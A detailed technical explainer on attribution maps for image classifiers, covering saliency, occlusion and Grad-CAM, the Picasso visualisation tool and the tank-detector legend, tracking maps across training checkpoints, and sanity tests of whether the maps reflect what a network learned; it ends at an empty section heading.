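If the derivatives at a pixel are 0.02 for red, −0.05 for green and 0.01 for blue, its saliency is 0.05, the largest absolute value of the three. The sign is lost, so the map does not show that more green would lower the score. Each published map is the average of ten maps, computed from ten cropped and mirrored versions of the photograph.

They took the derivative of the logit, not the probability. In the first section's example, the network gave espresso 66.5% and orange 24.5%. The derivative of espresso's probability with respect to orange's logit is −0.665 × 0.245, about −0.163, so a pixel that affects only the orange logit would show up in a map of espresso's probability. Simonyan and colleagues gave a similar reason for using the logit when they synthesised images for whole classes, since an optimiser can raise one class's probability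 just by lowering the other classes' scores.

Simonyan and colleagues used saliency maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. They treated the most salient 5% of pixels as samples of the object and the least salient 30% as samples of the background. Because the map might mark only the object's most distinctive part, they used colour to extend the object region. Their top-5 error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but they had trained their network only on image labels, without boxes showing where the objects were.

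### A saliency map worked by hand

A three-pixel image and a network with one ReLU unit are enough to show what the derivative leaves out. Let the class score be

S = 2 · ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₃

At the image (0.6, 0.2, 0.5), the difference x₁ − x₂ is 0.4, so the unit is active and S = 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3. A small increase in x₁ raises the score by twice as much, and a small increase in x₂ lowers it by twice as much. The gradient is (2, −2, 1), and the saliency map is (2, 2, 1).

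At (0.2, 0.6, 0.5), the difference is −0.4, so ReLU outputs zero. The score is 0.5 and the gradient is (0, 0, 1). The saliency map is now zero at both pixels that feed the unit with the largest weight, although the network has not changed. An edge detector that is inactive on an image contributes nothing to that image's saliency map, even if its inactivity is the reason the score is low.

The map also describes only the effect of tiny changes to this one image. At the second image, raising x₁ from 0.2 to 0.3 doesn't change the score, as the gradient predicts, but raising it to 0.8 switches the unit on and lifts the score to 0.9.

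Occlusion measures larger changes. The table shows how far the score drops when each pixel is covered on its own, first with black (0) and then with mid-grey (0.5). A negative drop means the score went up.

| Image and measurement | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.5): saliency | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.5): drop with black | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.5): drop with mid-grey | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
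| (0.2, 0.6, 0.5): saliency | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.2, 0.6, 0.5): drop with black | 0 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| (0.2, 0.6, 0.5): drop with mid-grey | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the first image, occlusion ranks x₁ as the most important pixel when the fill is black and x₂ when it is grey, while the saliency map ranks the two equally. For the second, covering x₂ with black reveals the inactive unit, which does not show up in the gradient. Covering x₂ with grey does not reveal it, because x₂ is still larger than x₁. The third pixel is already mid-grey, so covering it with grey has no effect.

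### How the two maps compare in practice

Occlusion needs only the network's output, so it works on a classifier whose weights are secret. It takes 170 passes in the example above, and the size of the square limits the map's detail. Computing a saliency map requires access to the network's internals, but it takes only one backward pass and gives a value for every pixel.

That fine detail is usually speckled because neighbouring pixels feed into different combinations of active units, and the derivative jumps whenever a ReLU switches on or off. SmoothGrad, a common remedy, averages the gradients from many copies of the image, each with random noise added. In the toy network at (0.2, 0.6, 0.5), noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 on each pixel would switch the silent unit on in about 8% of the copies. The averaged gradient would be roughly (0.16, −0.16, 1), which includes a small contribution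 from that unit. SmoothGrad needs one backward pass per copy, and the user has to choose the noise level.

Some of the speckle comes from the network rather than the method. Bansal and colleagues computed plain gradients for networks trained to withstand tiny, deliberately misleading changes to their input. The resulting maps showed clear outlines, such as the rim and stem of a goblet, without any smoothing. These networks were less accurate on ImageNet, scoring 51% and 56%, while the ordinary versions scored 69% and 76%.

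The two approaches can pick out different parts of the same object, even at the same resolution. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* compared the top 5% of pixels ranked by gradient with the top 5% ranked by the effect of removing each pixel individually. The gradient mostly selected pixels on the object itself, and removal selected its outline. Both approaches fail when evidence is redundant. In the two-seal formula, the ReLU is inactive when both seals are in view, so the gradient is zero for each seal, as is the occlusion drop.

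### Grad-CAM

Later tools often use a third kind of attribution map, Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed to be cheap like a saliency map and less noisy. It stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, where units respond to parts of objects but still keep track of position. For each feature map Aₖ, it averages the derivative of the class logit over all positions to get one weight αₖ. It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets negative totals to zero:

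map(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

If two feature maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.2, a position where their activations are 4 and 5 scores 2 − 1 = 1. A position with activations of 1 and 6 scores zero because its sum, 0.5 − 1.2, is negative. For VGG-16 the result is a 14 by 14 grid, about as coarse as the 169-pass occlusion map, but it takes only one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps with occlusion maps over 2,510 photographs and found a rank correlation of 0.254. That is higher than the 0.168 for guided backpropagation, but too low for a Grad-CAM map to replace an occlusion map.

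## Picasso: a web application for inspecting image classifiers

Picasso draws occlusion maps and saliency maps for a user's trained network and shows them in a web browser. Ryan Henderson and Rasmus Rothe wrote it at Merantix, an AI company in Berlin, and released it in May 2017. It is free under the Eclipse Public License, which allows commercial use but requires anyone who distributes a modified version to make the changed source code available.

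Merantix used neural networks in several industries and wanted the same standard visualisations for all of them. The developers' introduction, *Eclipse Picasso* (Eclipse Foundation), gives three examples: finding out why a car's vision system fails to mark the road or detect an object, why some advertisements get more clicks than others, and which regions of a CT or X-ray image contain irregularities. Burger (2017), in *Creation Review*, describes the tool as a joint effort with the car-parts maker Bosch that helps validate self-driving systems.

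Other tools already covered parts of this. The Deep Visualization Toolbox, which Jason Yosinski and others released in 2015, shows the activations of a network's units live for images from a webcam. It was built for Caffe, a framework (a software library for defining and training networks). The library keras-vis computes saliency maps, Grad-CAM maps and synthetic images for networks built in another framework, Keras, but the user has to call it from a program. TensorBoard, which comes with Google's framework TensorFlow, mainly plots loss and accuracy during training and draws the network's graph of operations.

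Henderson and Rothe objected that such tools were often tied to one framework, or even to one model. Picasso used existing kinds of map, but its web page let users upload a photograph and get a map back for networks built in Keras or TensorFlow. It also offered a simple way to add further visualisations.

### From configuration file to finished map

One of Picasso's bundled examples is a small network trained on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. To use it, an engineer first writes a configuration file. According to Picasso's *Settings*, this file gives the name and location of a Python class that describes the model, and the directory that holds the checkpoint. For a TensorFlow network, it also specifies where the image enters the network and where the class probabilities come out. The Python class determines the framework, since it must extend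 either Picasso's Keras model or its TensorFlow model.

The class contains the functions that only the network's owner can write. Picasso's *Using your own models* describes two of them. The first, `preprocess`, turns an uploaded picture into the kind of array the network takes as input. For MNIST, it converts the picture to grey, shrinks it to 28 by 28 pixels and divides every value by 255, so a pixel of 51 becomes 0.2. If the engineer forgets the division, the mistake is easy to miss because the array still has the right shape and the network still returns ten probabilities. But the maps then show how the network behaves on inputs 255 times brighter than any in its training data.

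The second function, `decode_prob`, attaches class names to the output. For MNIST, the names are the digits 0 to 9. VGG-16, the other network that comes with Picasso, has 1,000 classes, so its version returns only the most probable ones. The developers' introduction lists a third function, `postprocess`, which reshapes a flattened layer into an image for visualisations that need it, such as saliency maps.

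The engineer then starts Flask, a small web framework for Python, and opens the application in a browser. The landing page lists the available visualisations. If the chosen one has settings, Picasso generates a page for them. The user uploads one or more images, which Flask opens and saves in a temporary folder. The visualisation code runs them through `preprocess`, the network and `decode_prob`, and a web-page template lays out the results. Only the setup requires programming, so a colleague who has never written code can test the network on new photographs.

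Picasso makes three assumptions about the network:

- It has one definite entry point and one definite exit, typically for images and class probabilities.
- Both can handle any number of images at a time.
- The part of the network under study needs no other input.

The second assumption suits occlusion maps, which need the network's output for many altered copies of a photograph. The third excludes, for example, a medical classifier that takes the patient's age along with the X-ray. Keras networks that are a simple chain of layers should meet all three assumptions without further work. The developers hoped to remove these limits later.

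### Adding a visualisation

A new visualisation consists of a Python class and an HTML template with the same name. Picasso's *Making your own visualizations* shows how to build one called FunViz, which only prints class probabilities beside each image. The class extends a base class and has one essential method, `make_visualization`, which receives the uploaded images and the path of a folder for any pictures it produces. In FunViz, this method prepares the images, runs the network, attaches the class names and returns a list with one entry per image. The template loops over this list and writes a table.

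Adding settings takes a few more lines of code. FunViz declares a "Display" setting with the options 1, 2 and 3, and Picasso turns this into a page where the user picks how many classes to show.

The class and the template must use the same names, but Picasso doesn't enforce this. The tutorial's class stores each image's name as `input_file_name`, while its template reads `filename`, so the printed example would fail to show the name or load the picture.

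A more serious limit is that the visualisation still depends on the framework. FunViz runs the network by calling a TensorFlow session, the object that executed computations in the first version of TensorFlow. This works for Keras too, but only because Keras could run on TensorFlow. Keras could also run on another library, Theano, and according to the project's notes such models should work in principle, but nobody had tried them. Picasso's parts are easy to replace as long as TensorFlow runs underneath, but adding a third framework would mean imitating a TensorFlow session or rewriting the visualisations.

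### The tank story

Henderson and Rothe introduced Picasso with AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of the army tank detector story. The US Army wants a neural network to find camouflaged tanks. Researchers take 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, train the network on half of each set, and find that it classifies the other half perfectly. The Pentagon then runs its own tests, and the network does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

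The 100 photographs the researchers held out came from the same outings as the training photographs, so, like the test set of stars and moons, they could not reveal the proxy feature.

It probably never happened. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, collected versions of it in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and found that almost every detail varies. The tanks may be American, Soviet or made of plywood. In a 1992 article by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, the tanks were photographed on a sunny day and the empty woods on a cloudy one, the reverse of Yudkowsky's version. Other versions blame the angle of the shadows or differences in how a laboratory developed two rolls of film. One person recalled a version about pigeons, heard in 1984.

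None of the tellers cites a first-hand report. The Dreyfus article calls the story a "legend", though Hubert Dreyfus left that word out when he retold it in a book the same year. Jeff Kaufman also looked for the origin. In *Detecting Tanks*, he considered a widely used image collection but ruled it out because the 1992 article showed that the story was already circulating.

The best lead is an email that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin sent to Yudkowsky in 2013. Fredkin recalled a meeting in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, where a speaker described a network trained to detect tanks in pictures of a field. Fredkin suggested at the meeting that one picture was taken in sunshine and the other under cloud, and that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones, though he did not claim that anyone had checked.

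Branwen thinks the speaker was probably presenting work by Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall, who developed a system for recognising tanks in aerial photographs in the early 1960s. This is a conjecture, since Fredkin names neither the speaker nor the paper. Kanal later wrote that the system worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, which would explain why no published reply followed. An early report on the project also describes an edge-finding step that removes absolute brightness, so this system may not have been able to make the mistake in the story. Still, an audience question that was later retold as fact fits the evidence better than a failed military project that left no trace.

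Henderson and Rothe call the story "possibly apocryphal" and say its point holds either way. Branwen accepts that biased training data is a real problem but thinks the story exaggerates it. He argues that a modern convolutional network would be unlikely to rely on overall brightness, because engineers often standardise the brightness of the images and add randomly lightened and darkened copies. They also usually start from a network already trained on ImageNet, whose images come from many photographers and settings.

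### The tank test

To show what Picasso could have done for the Army, Henderson and Rothe gave it a photograph of a tank and a VGG-16 network pretrained on ImageNet. The network gave "tank" a probability of 94%. They wanted to know whether the prediction was based on the tank or on something else in the picture, such as the sky.

In the occlusion map, the sky was bright and the treads were dark. Picasso plots the probability that remains when each region is covered, so covering a bright region has little effect. Covering part of the treads lowered the probability of "tank" and raised that of "half-track", a military vehicle with wheels at the front and tracks at the back. For a second photograph, of a half-track, the network gave the correct class a high probability until the square covered the wheels, and then "tank" became more likely.

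Brightness has the opposite meaning in Picasso's saliency map, where a bright pixel matters because its derivative is large. The brightest pixels were mostly on the tank, and the surroundings were largely dark. A reader who applied one map's colour code to the other would wrongly conclude that the network had used the sky to classify the picture.

The results are sensible, and the half-track example is the most convincing. If a network classified images by the weather, covering the wheels with a square shouldn't change its answer from one vehicle to the other. But Henderson and Rothe chose a network they already knew was good at recognising tanks. Its 1,000 classes include both tanks and half-tracks, and the weather doesn't distinguish them. The test therefore shows the maps only for a network that works well, and leaves open what they look like for one that has learned a proxy feature and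 whether a user would notice the problem.

For the proxy feature in the story, the difference could be surprisingly small. Imagine a classifier with two classes, "tank" and "no tank", that responds only to the average brightness of the picture, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Let the difference between its logits be

50 × (0.45 − average brightness)

A dull photograph with an average of 0.40 gets a difference of 2.5, which makes the probability of "tank" 92.4%. A 32-pixel square covers about 2% of a 224-by-224-pixel image. The table shows what happens when a mid-grey (0.5) square covers a patch of pale sky or dark tank.

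| Region under the square | Its brightness | New average | Probability of "tank" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.400 | 92.4% |
| Sky | 0.8 | 0.394 | 94.3% |
| Tank | 0.2 | 0.406 | 90.0% |

If the map's colours run from the lowest value to the highest, the sky is bright and the tank is dark, just as in the map of the healthy network. The fault is visible only in the size of the effect, which is so small that the map would be almost uniform on a fixed scale from 0 to 100%. Henderson and Rothe report a stronger effect, since VGG-16 could not classify the picture successfully with parts such as the treads missing. The imaginary classifier's fault would be clearer in the saliency map, which is a single flat colour because every pixel has exactly the same derivative. Branwen expects a brightness detector to be recognisable in roughly this way, from a heatmap that has no particular focus.

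A bright sky in the occlusion map is also weak evidence that the network doesn't use the sky. Suppose a classifier outputs "tank" only if it detects both treads and clouds. Covering the treads with a square darkens the map there, but a square over the sky leaves most of the clouds visible. As with the two seals, the region stays bright even though the output depends on it. The tank test is therefore much stronger evidence that the treads matter than that the sky doesn't.

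A direct test would have required a network with a known fault. Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues ran such a test in 2016 for LIME, another method for explaining a single prediction. They deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Branwen quotes their finding that almost all participants identified the problem after seeing the explanations, and that their trust in the classifier fell. Nobody at Merantix reported a comparable experiment with Picasso. The company could easily have photographed tanks under cloud and empty forest in sunshine, trained a network on the pictures, and asked people who didn't know about the weather what the maps suggested.

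### What "learning process" means in the title

Picasso loads a single checkpoint, although the title of its journal article, *Picasso: A Modular Framework for Visualizing the Learning Process of Neural Network Image Classifiers*, suggests a tool that follows a network as it learns. If the directory contains several checkpoints, Picasso uses the latest, so a user who wants to see an earlier one has to point the configuration to a directory without the later ones. The application has no timeline or view that compares two checkpoints, though a user can run it once for each.

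On the June 2017 package page, Henderson and Rothe cite the paper by a plainer title, *Picasso: A Neural Network Visualizer*, so the phrase seems to have been added in the journal version. In the introduction published by the Eclipse Foundation, the developers call the two kinds of map a "sanity check on the learning process", by which they appear to mean a check on what training has produced. That is a reasonable use of the words, and such a check can be useful during a run as well as at the end, but it doesn't show when or how the network came to depend on the treads.

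Maurice Burger's project proposal to the Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source software, defines Picasso's scope as connecting trained networks to visualisations, handling image uploads and providing some useful defaults. It excludes monitoring loss and accuracy and drawing the graph of operations, because TensorBoard already did both.

### After 2017

Burger submitted the proposal on 9 June 2017 to gain the foundation's legal and administrative support, and the developers hoped that its name would attract contributors. They planned interactive visualisations, maps for segmentation networks (which label every pixel instead of the whole image) and an interface through which other programs could request maps. Version 0.2.0, released two days before the proposal, already included a basic form of that interface. Picasso (2017) documents the requests a program can send to upload images,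 list the visualisations and run one of them.

The Eclipse Foundation approved the proposal and created the project, whose page lists a successful creation review dated 19 July 2017 but no releases. The code stayed in Merantix's own repository, which was last changed on 12 March 2018, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. Version 0.2.0 is still the latest release on the Python package index. The repository had over 600 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users) within a month of its release. By May 2025 it had 1,002 stars and 19 open issues. Merantix never formally archived the repository, but it had gone seven years without a change.

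Picasso is unlikely to run on current frameworks without changes. Its visualisations use TensorFlow sessions, but in TensorFlow 2 programs instead call the network like an ordinary function. TensorFlow 2 keeps many of the old commands in a compatibility module, so the visualisations might need only modest changes, but the code that loads Keras models would also need work. For someone who only wants to try the examples, it is probably easier to install Python and TensorFlow versions from 2017 in an isolated environment.

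## Repeating the maps throughout training

Picasso maps from different training checkpoints show how the network changed, but only if everything else stayed the same.

### What has to stay fixed

Probe images are a fixed set of pictures that a researcher runs through every checkpoint. Some of Zeiler and Fergus's training-time visualisations jumped because the underlying photograph changed, and a fixed set prevents this. For the army's tank detector, a good set would contain pictures of tanks and of empty forest, each in both cloudy and sunny weather. The images should come from outside the training set because the network may overfit.

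The target class must also stay the same throughout the series. Early in training, the highest-scoring class for a photograph of a tank may be "half-track" or something unrelated, so a tool that maps whichever class scores highest would switch classes partway through.

The settings include the size, step and colour of the occluding square and, for SmoothGrad, the random noise itself. The network should be in evaluation mode, which turns off dropout, a training technique that disables random units. With dropout on, the same checkpoint gives a different map each time. The worked example in *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, the guide to the widely used attribution library Captum, switches to evaluation mode before computing anything.

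A series of feature maps can easily mislead when the images vary. For *In situ TensorView*, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2018) passed ImageNet photographs through a pretrained VGG-16 and added up the first layer's feature maps. The summed maps were smoother after 1,000 batches than after 10, and they attributed this to training. But they also describe the weights as pretrained and fixed. If so, the maps became smoother only because more photographs were added to them.

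### One scale for every map

Simonyan and colleagues took the derivative of the logit, and over a training run this choice matters even more than it does for a single map. In a two-class model, let z be the target class's logit minus the other class's. The probability of the target class is p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), and the chain rule gives, for any pixel x,

∂p/∂x = p(1 − p) × ∂z/∂x

The table follows a pixel whose logit derivative is 2 at every checkpoint.

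| Probability of the target class | p(1 − p) | Derivative of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.0198 |

The network is equally sensitive to the pixel throughout, but a map of probability derivatives looks about 25 times weaker at a predicted probability of 99% than at 50%. Even if the logit derivative had tripled to 6, the probability derivative at 99% would be only 0.059, and the map would still look eight times weaker than at 50%.

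With more classes, the same factor, p(1 − p), multiplies the difference between the target logit's derivative and a weighted average of the other logits' derivatives. A network with 1,000 classes starts training with p near 0.001, where the factor is also about 0.001. As p rises, the probability maps would therefore brighten until p reached 50% and then fade, even if that difference never changed.

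Occlusion maps of probabilities also fade. If covering a patch lowers z by 1, a probability of 50% falls by 23 percentage points, but a probability of 99% falls by only 1.7.

Plotting logits removes this distortion, but many tools then rescale each map so that its largest value gets the brightest colour. For example, three pixels might have saliencies of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01 at one checkpoint and 1, 2 and 1 at a later one. After separate rescaling, both maps show 0.5, 1 and 0.5, which hides the hundredfold increase. Weak random speckle from the start of training also appears at full brightness. *Vanilla Saliency and SmoothGrad* lists this kind of normalisation as the default in the Keras library tf-keras-vis.

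The remedy is to store the raw values and divide every map by the largest value in the whole series, so that brightness shows strength on a shared scale. Early maps may then be almost black, so it helps to add a second row in which each map is scaled separately to show its shape, with its maximum printed underneath. Strength should be interpreted with care even when the maps use logits, because doubling all of a network's logits also doubles their derivatives without changing which class ranks first. Even a well-made series can misrepresent what the network computes, and detecting this takes separate tests.

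### Saved checkpoints or a callback

Evenly spaced checkpoints tend to miss the start of training, when the weights move fastest. Chen and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST digits for 40 epochs, or 44,000 iterations. They picked three first-layer weights arbitrarily and plotted their values as a path through three-dimensional space, then did the same for three other trios. All four paths were fairly straight for roughly the first 100 to 200 iterations, less than a fifth of the first epoch, and then wandered. This pattern was judged by eye from twelve weights in one small network, but it is a good reason to save checkpoints often at the beginning.

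One possible schedule saves the weights at iterations 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and so on, up to 20,000 and then 44,000. That makes 16 checkpoints, nine of them in the first 200 iterations. Chen and colleagues put VGG-16's weights at about 580 megabytes, so 16 copies would take about 9.3 gigabytes. Saving a copy at every one of the 44,000 iterations would take 25.5 terabytes.

The alternative is a callback, a function that the training loop calls at set moments, usually after each epoch. A callback for attribution maps runs the probe images through the current weights and saves the maps. It needs no stored weights, and an engineer can check the maps during training and stop a run that is going wrong. The Keras activation callback in wandb_callbacks, a small add-on library, logs activations for a set of sample images every five epochs by default. That interval is far too coarse for the start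 of training, but Keras also supports callbacks after each batch, which can log more often.

Callbacks slow training. With the earlier 169-position occlusion grid, 20 probe images need 3,400 forward passes each time the callback runs. This adds very little to an epoch of 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, but a substantial amount to an epoch of 5,000 images.

The greater drawback is that a callback records only what the engineer asked for in advance. If someone suspects halfway through the project that the classifier relies on the weather, they can still run saved checkpoints on new photographs of sunny forests. If a callback kept only coloured pictures, its maps can't even share a colour scale, because the largest value in the series is unknown until the run ends. It is safest to use a callback for a quick look and save checkpoints for the analysis.

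### Tools and their condition in 2026

The machine-learning company Sicara began tf-explain in 2019 to bring attribution maps into TensorFlow training. In their announcement on Theodo's website, the developers argue that checking whether the maps look reasonable in the first three epochs can save hours on a failed run. The package page, *Interpretability Callbacks for Tensorflow 2.0*, lists seven methods, including plain gradients, occlusion, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, each with its own callback. The user supplies the images and the class number once, before training starts, so both stay fixed. The maps appear in TensorBoard.

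tf-explain's scaling has been less reliable. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of tf-explain*, version 0.3.0 corrected the plain gradients to use raw scores instead of softmax outputs. Before that, the callback produced series with the p(1 − p) distortion, and users could recompute the maps only if they had saved checkpoints. Version 0.2.1 had already switched from normalising a whole grid of maps together to normalising each image separately. This makes faint maps easier to see but removes the common scale within a grid. Neither method gives a common scale across epochs.

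The latest release of tf-explain, 0.3.1, is more than four years old, and its installation instructions are for Python 3.8 and TensorFlow 2.6. According to Ecosyste.ms, the code last changed in June 2024, and there were 47 open issues in May 2025. The repository was not archived then, but a new project would probably have to repair tf-explain or use an old version of TensorFlow.

Captum, the library for PyTorch, is better maintained. The *captum* page on the package index piwheels dates version 0.9.0 to 17 April 2026, about a year after 0.8.0. Version 0.9.0 requires Python 3.10 and PyTorch 2.3 or later, and offers saliency maps, occlusion, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and the deconvnet. PyTorch users generally write their own training loop, so they can call Captum inside it or load checkpoints afterwards. They also have to choose which output to use, because Captum differentiates whatever the model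 returns. A model that ends in softmax will give derivatives of the probabilities. The developers stopped supporting the interactive viewer, Captum Insights, after version 0.8.0.

Unlike both of these, In situ TensorView shows weights and activations instead of attribution maps. It connects TensorFlow to ParaView, a program that scientists use to view large simulations. One snapshot of VGG-16's first-layer activations contains about three million points. Saving it as a binary file instead of a text file reduces its size from 85 to 35 megabytes and its loading time from about a minute to two to three seconds. TensorView can also send the data straight to ParaView during training, without using a file.

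Chen and colleagues used this live view to find filters in their MNIST network whose feature maps were highly correlated. They merged these filters, reducing the first layer from 16 filters to 12 within five epochs. Their formula assumes that two merged filters have nearly equal activations, but two filters can be perfectly correlated even when one's activations are always twice the other's. The pruned network reached 99.17% accuracy after 40 epochs. They give no figure for the unpruned network, so the effect of merging on accuracy is unknown.

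### Saliency at successive checkpoints

Howard, Qi and Silva (2026), in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*, computed saliency at every epoch for a one-dimensional convolutional network, which slides its filters along a sequence of numbers instead of an image. Each sequence describes an elliptic curve, the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − x + 1. The sequence has 1,229 entries, one for each prime below 10,000, and each entry reflects how many solutions the equation has modulo that prime. The network has to separate curves of rank 0, which have finitely many solutions in fractions, from curves of rank 1, which have infinitely many. It classified 99.88% of 3,468 held-out curves correctly.

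For each class, Howard and colleagues took the derivative of the logit with respect to each of the 1,229 entries and averaged it over the held-out curves that the network assigned to that class. After epoch 1, the maps were unstructured noise. By epoch 4, they were smooth, and those for the two classes were near mirror images. By epoch 7, the sensitivity was concentrated on the small primes, where the average sequences of the two classes differ most. With batches of 512 curves, an epoch is only about 27 updates, so these changes took fewer than 200 updates.

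They divided each map by its own maximum and say that only the shape is meaningful, so a reader can't tell whether the network became more sensitive to small primes or less sensitive to large ones. The mirror image is also weaker evidence than it looks, because in a two-class network with the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradients at the two logits are always equal and opposite. Training therefore pushes the logits in opposite directions whatever the data. The averages also cover slightly different curves at each checkpoint, because the network's predictions change. Grouping the curves by their true rank would have kept the same curves in each average, though this matters little once almost every prediction is right.

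The concentration on small primes is more convincing because mathematicians already knew that the two classes differ there. Howard and colleagues claim only that the network gives weight to this region, not that it discovered the pattern.

The averaging would not transfer well to photographs. The first entry always belongs to the prime 2, so an average over thousands of curves has a clear meaning at each position. A tank can be anywhere in a picture, so an average over many photographs would blur it. A series for an image classifier therefore needs a separate map for each probe image.

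### A user study of training animations

In *NeuroViz*, Sharma and Rawassizadeh (2026) studied how people respond to watching a network train. Their browser tool animates a small fully connected network, with green pulses for activations moving forward and red pulses for error gradients moving back. The weights change when the red pulse arrives.

In a user study, 31 graduate students in computer science and data science compared NeuroViz with six other tools: TensorFlow Playground, CNN Explainer, GAN Lab, the network-diagram viewer Netron and two tools for language models. All the students had already studied neural networks. They spent five to seven minutes on each tool, in random order and without set tasks, and then filled in a questionnaire.

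NeuroViz had the highest average usability score, 81.0 out of 100, followed by TensorFlow Playground with 77.8. NeuroViz also had the lowest reported workload and the highest trust rating. But none of the three differences between it and TensorFlow Playground was statistically significant, and more students named Playground as the most effective tool (12 against 10).

Sharma and Rawassizadeh report that NeuroViz scored significantly better on usability than four of the other tools, but their test was stricter than necessary. They corrected for six comparisons twice, by multiplying each p-value by six and dividing the significance threshold by six. With only one correction, NeuroViz also scores significantly better than CNN Explainer on usability and better than every tool except Playground on workload.

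TensorFlow Playground is the most useful comparison because it also trains small feedforward networks, in which data flows only from input to output. NeuroViz adds animations of the backward pass and weight updates, but the study found no clear benefit from them. Of the 26 students who gave a clear answer, 19 said they had changed their view of how transparent neural networks are, but that question covered all seven tools.

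The questionnaire recorded the students' opinions of the tools, but no test measured what they had learned. The students also didn't have to find a fault in a network. NeuroViz doesn't support convolutional networks, and its built-in examples are small tables, such as four measurements per iris flower. The results therefore concern how well students feel they can follow training in a small feedforward network. They don't show whether a series of attribution maps would help an engineer notice that an image classifier has started to rely on the weather.

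## Tests of whether the maps show what a model has learned

An attribution map can look convincing for reasons unrelated to training. Researchers have investigated this in two main ways. Some change the network and check whether the map changes too. Others build a dataset with only one useful feature, so they know what a correct map should highlight.

### Randomising the weights layer by layer

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues reasoned that a map can help with debugging only if it depends on the network's weights. They took a trained Inception v3, a convolutional network for ImageNet photographs, and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 steps, from the output down to the first layer. After each step they recomputed the maps and compared them with the originals. They also tested small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of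 clothing.

This resembles running training backwards, and the last step gives a network much like the one at iteration 0. The steps in between are less realistic, because training from random weights changes all the layers together and doesn't pass through a stage with finished lower layers beneath random upper ones.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the trained weights disappeared. Guided backpropagation maps stayed the same even when every weight was random. So did the maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation picture by a Grad-CAM map. An engineer who drew such maps at every checkpoint could see a sharp outline of the object before training had begun. (The maps are not this insensitive in every network, as Nie and colleagues' test with VGG-16 showed.)

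Two other methods, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, gave mixed results. Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's derivative by the pixel's value. Integrated Gradients averages the derivatives along a path from a blank image to the photograph, then multiplies by the difference between the two images. With both methods, a bird's outline was still recognisable after several steps, but the signs of the attributions soon had no relation to the original ones.

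The outline appears because each derivative is multiplied by its pixel's value. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0. If the derivatives are (2, −1, 3, 1), the products are (0, −0.9, 2.4, 0). An unrelated set of derivatives, (−1, 2, −2, 3), gives (0, 1.8, −1.6, 0). Both maps are blank where the image is black and strong where it is bright.

Convolution can also produce edges in a saliency map without any training. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a network that applies one filter and ReLU, then sums the results over all positions. A one-dimensional version might have the weights (−1, 0, 1), a bias of −0.5 and the pixels (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1). The unit is active only at the two positions beside the step in brightness. The derivatives of the output with respect to the pixels are (0, 0, −1, −1, 1, 1, 0, 0), so the saliency map marks only the edge.

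A second test used networks trained on shuffled labels until they matched those labels for over 95% of the training images. Such a network can only memorise, so it does no better than chance on new images. Its gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps differed clearly from those of a properly trained network. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, which a viewer could easily mistake for a sensible explanation.

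Picasso's saliency map is the plain gradient, which passed both tests. Adebayo and colleagues did not test occlusion maps, but these maps consist of the network's outputs, so they change when the outputs do.

### How to compare two maps

Whether a method passes depends partly on how similarity is measured. One measure in the 2018 tests, Spearman's rank correlation, compares the order of the values in two maps. If randomising a layer changes the attributions from (4, −3, 2, −1) to (4, 3, −2, −1), the rank correlation is 0.2. Dropping the signs first makes the two maps identical, so the correlation is 1. This is why Integrated Gradients and gradient × input appeared to fail when the signs were dropped and pass when they were kept. Simonyan and colleagues' saliency maps drop the signs, so the version without signs is closer to what a viewer sees.

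Another measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the average brightness, contrast and pattern of two images, and equals 1 if they are identical. By this measure, the Grad-CAM maps of Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as the guided backpropagation maps did. Adebayo and colleagues still count Grad-CAM as passing, because its maps visibly changed.

In newer work too, the result of the randomisation test can depend on how similarity is measured. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches. After randomisation, the network's maps resemble the originals more by Pearson correlation, which uses the values themselves, than by rank correlation, so a claim that a method passed the test means little unless it's clear which measure was used.

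*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) raises a different objection, that the result depends on the images and the task. If a photograph contains one object on a plain background, the maps for a trained network and a random one may both highlight the object because there is little else to highlight. Its modified test uses images with several objects, only one of which determines the label. In this test, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the relevant object, and their maps looked different from the ones they produced for a random network.

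These results are compatible. Guided backpropagation can draw a plausible object even for an untrained network, but its maps can also change with training when the image contains more than one thing the network could use to classify it. This is a reason to track a classifier's training with probe images that contain both the intended object and other things the network might have learned to use.

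### Images with only one useful feature

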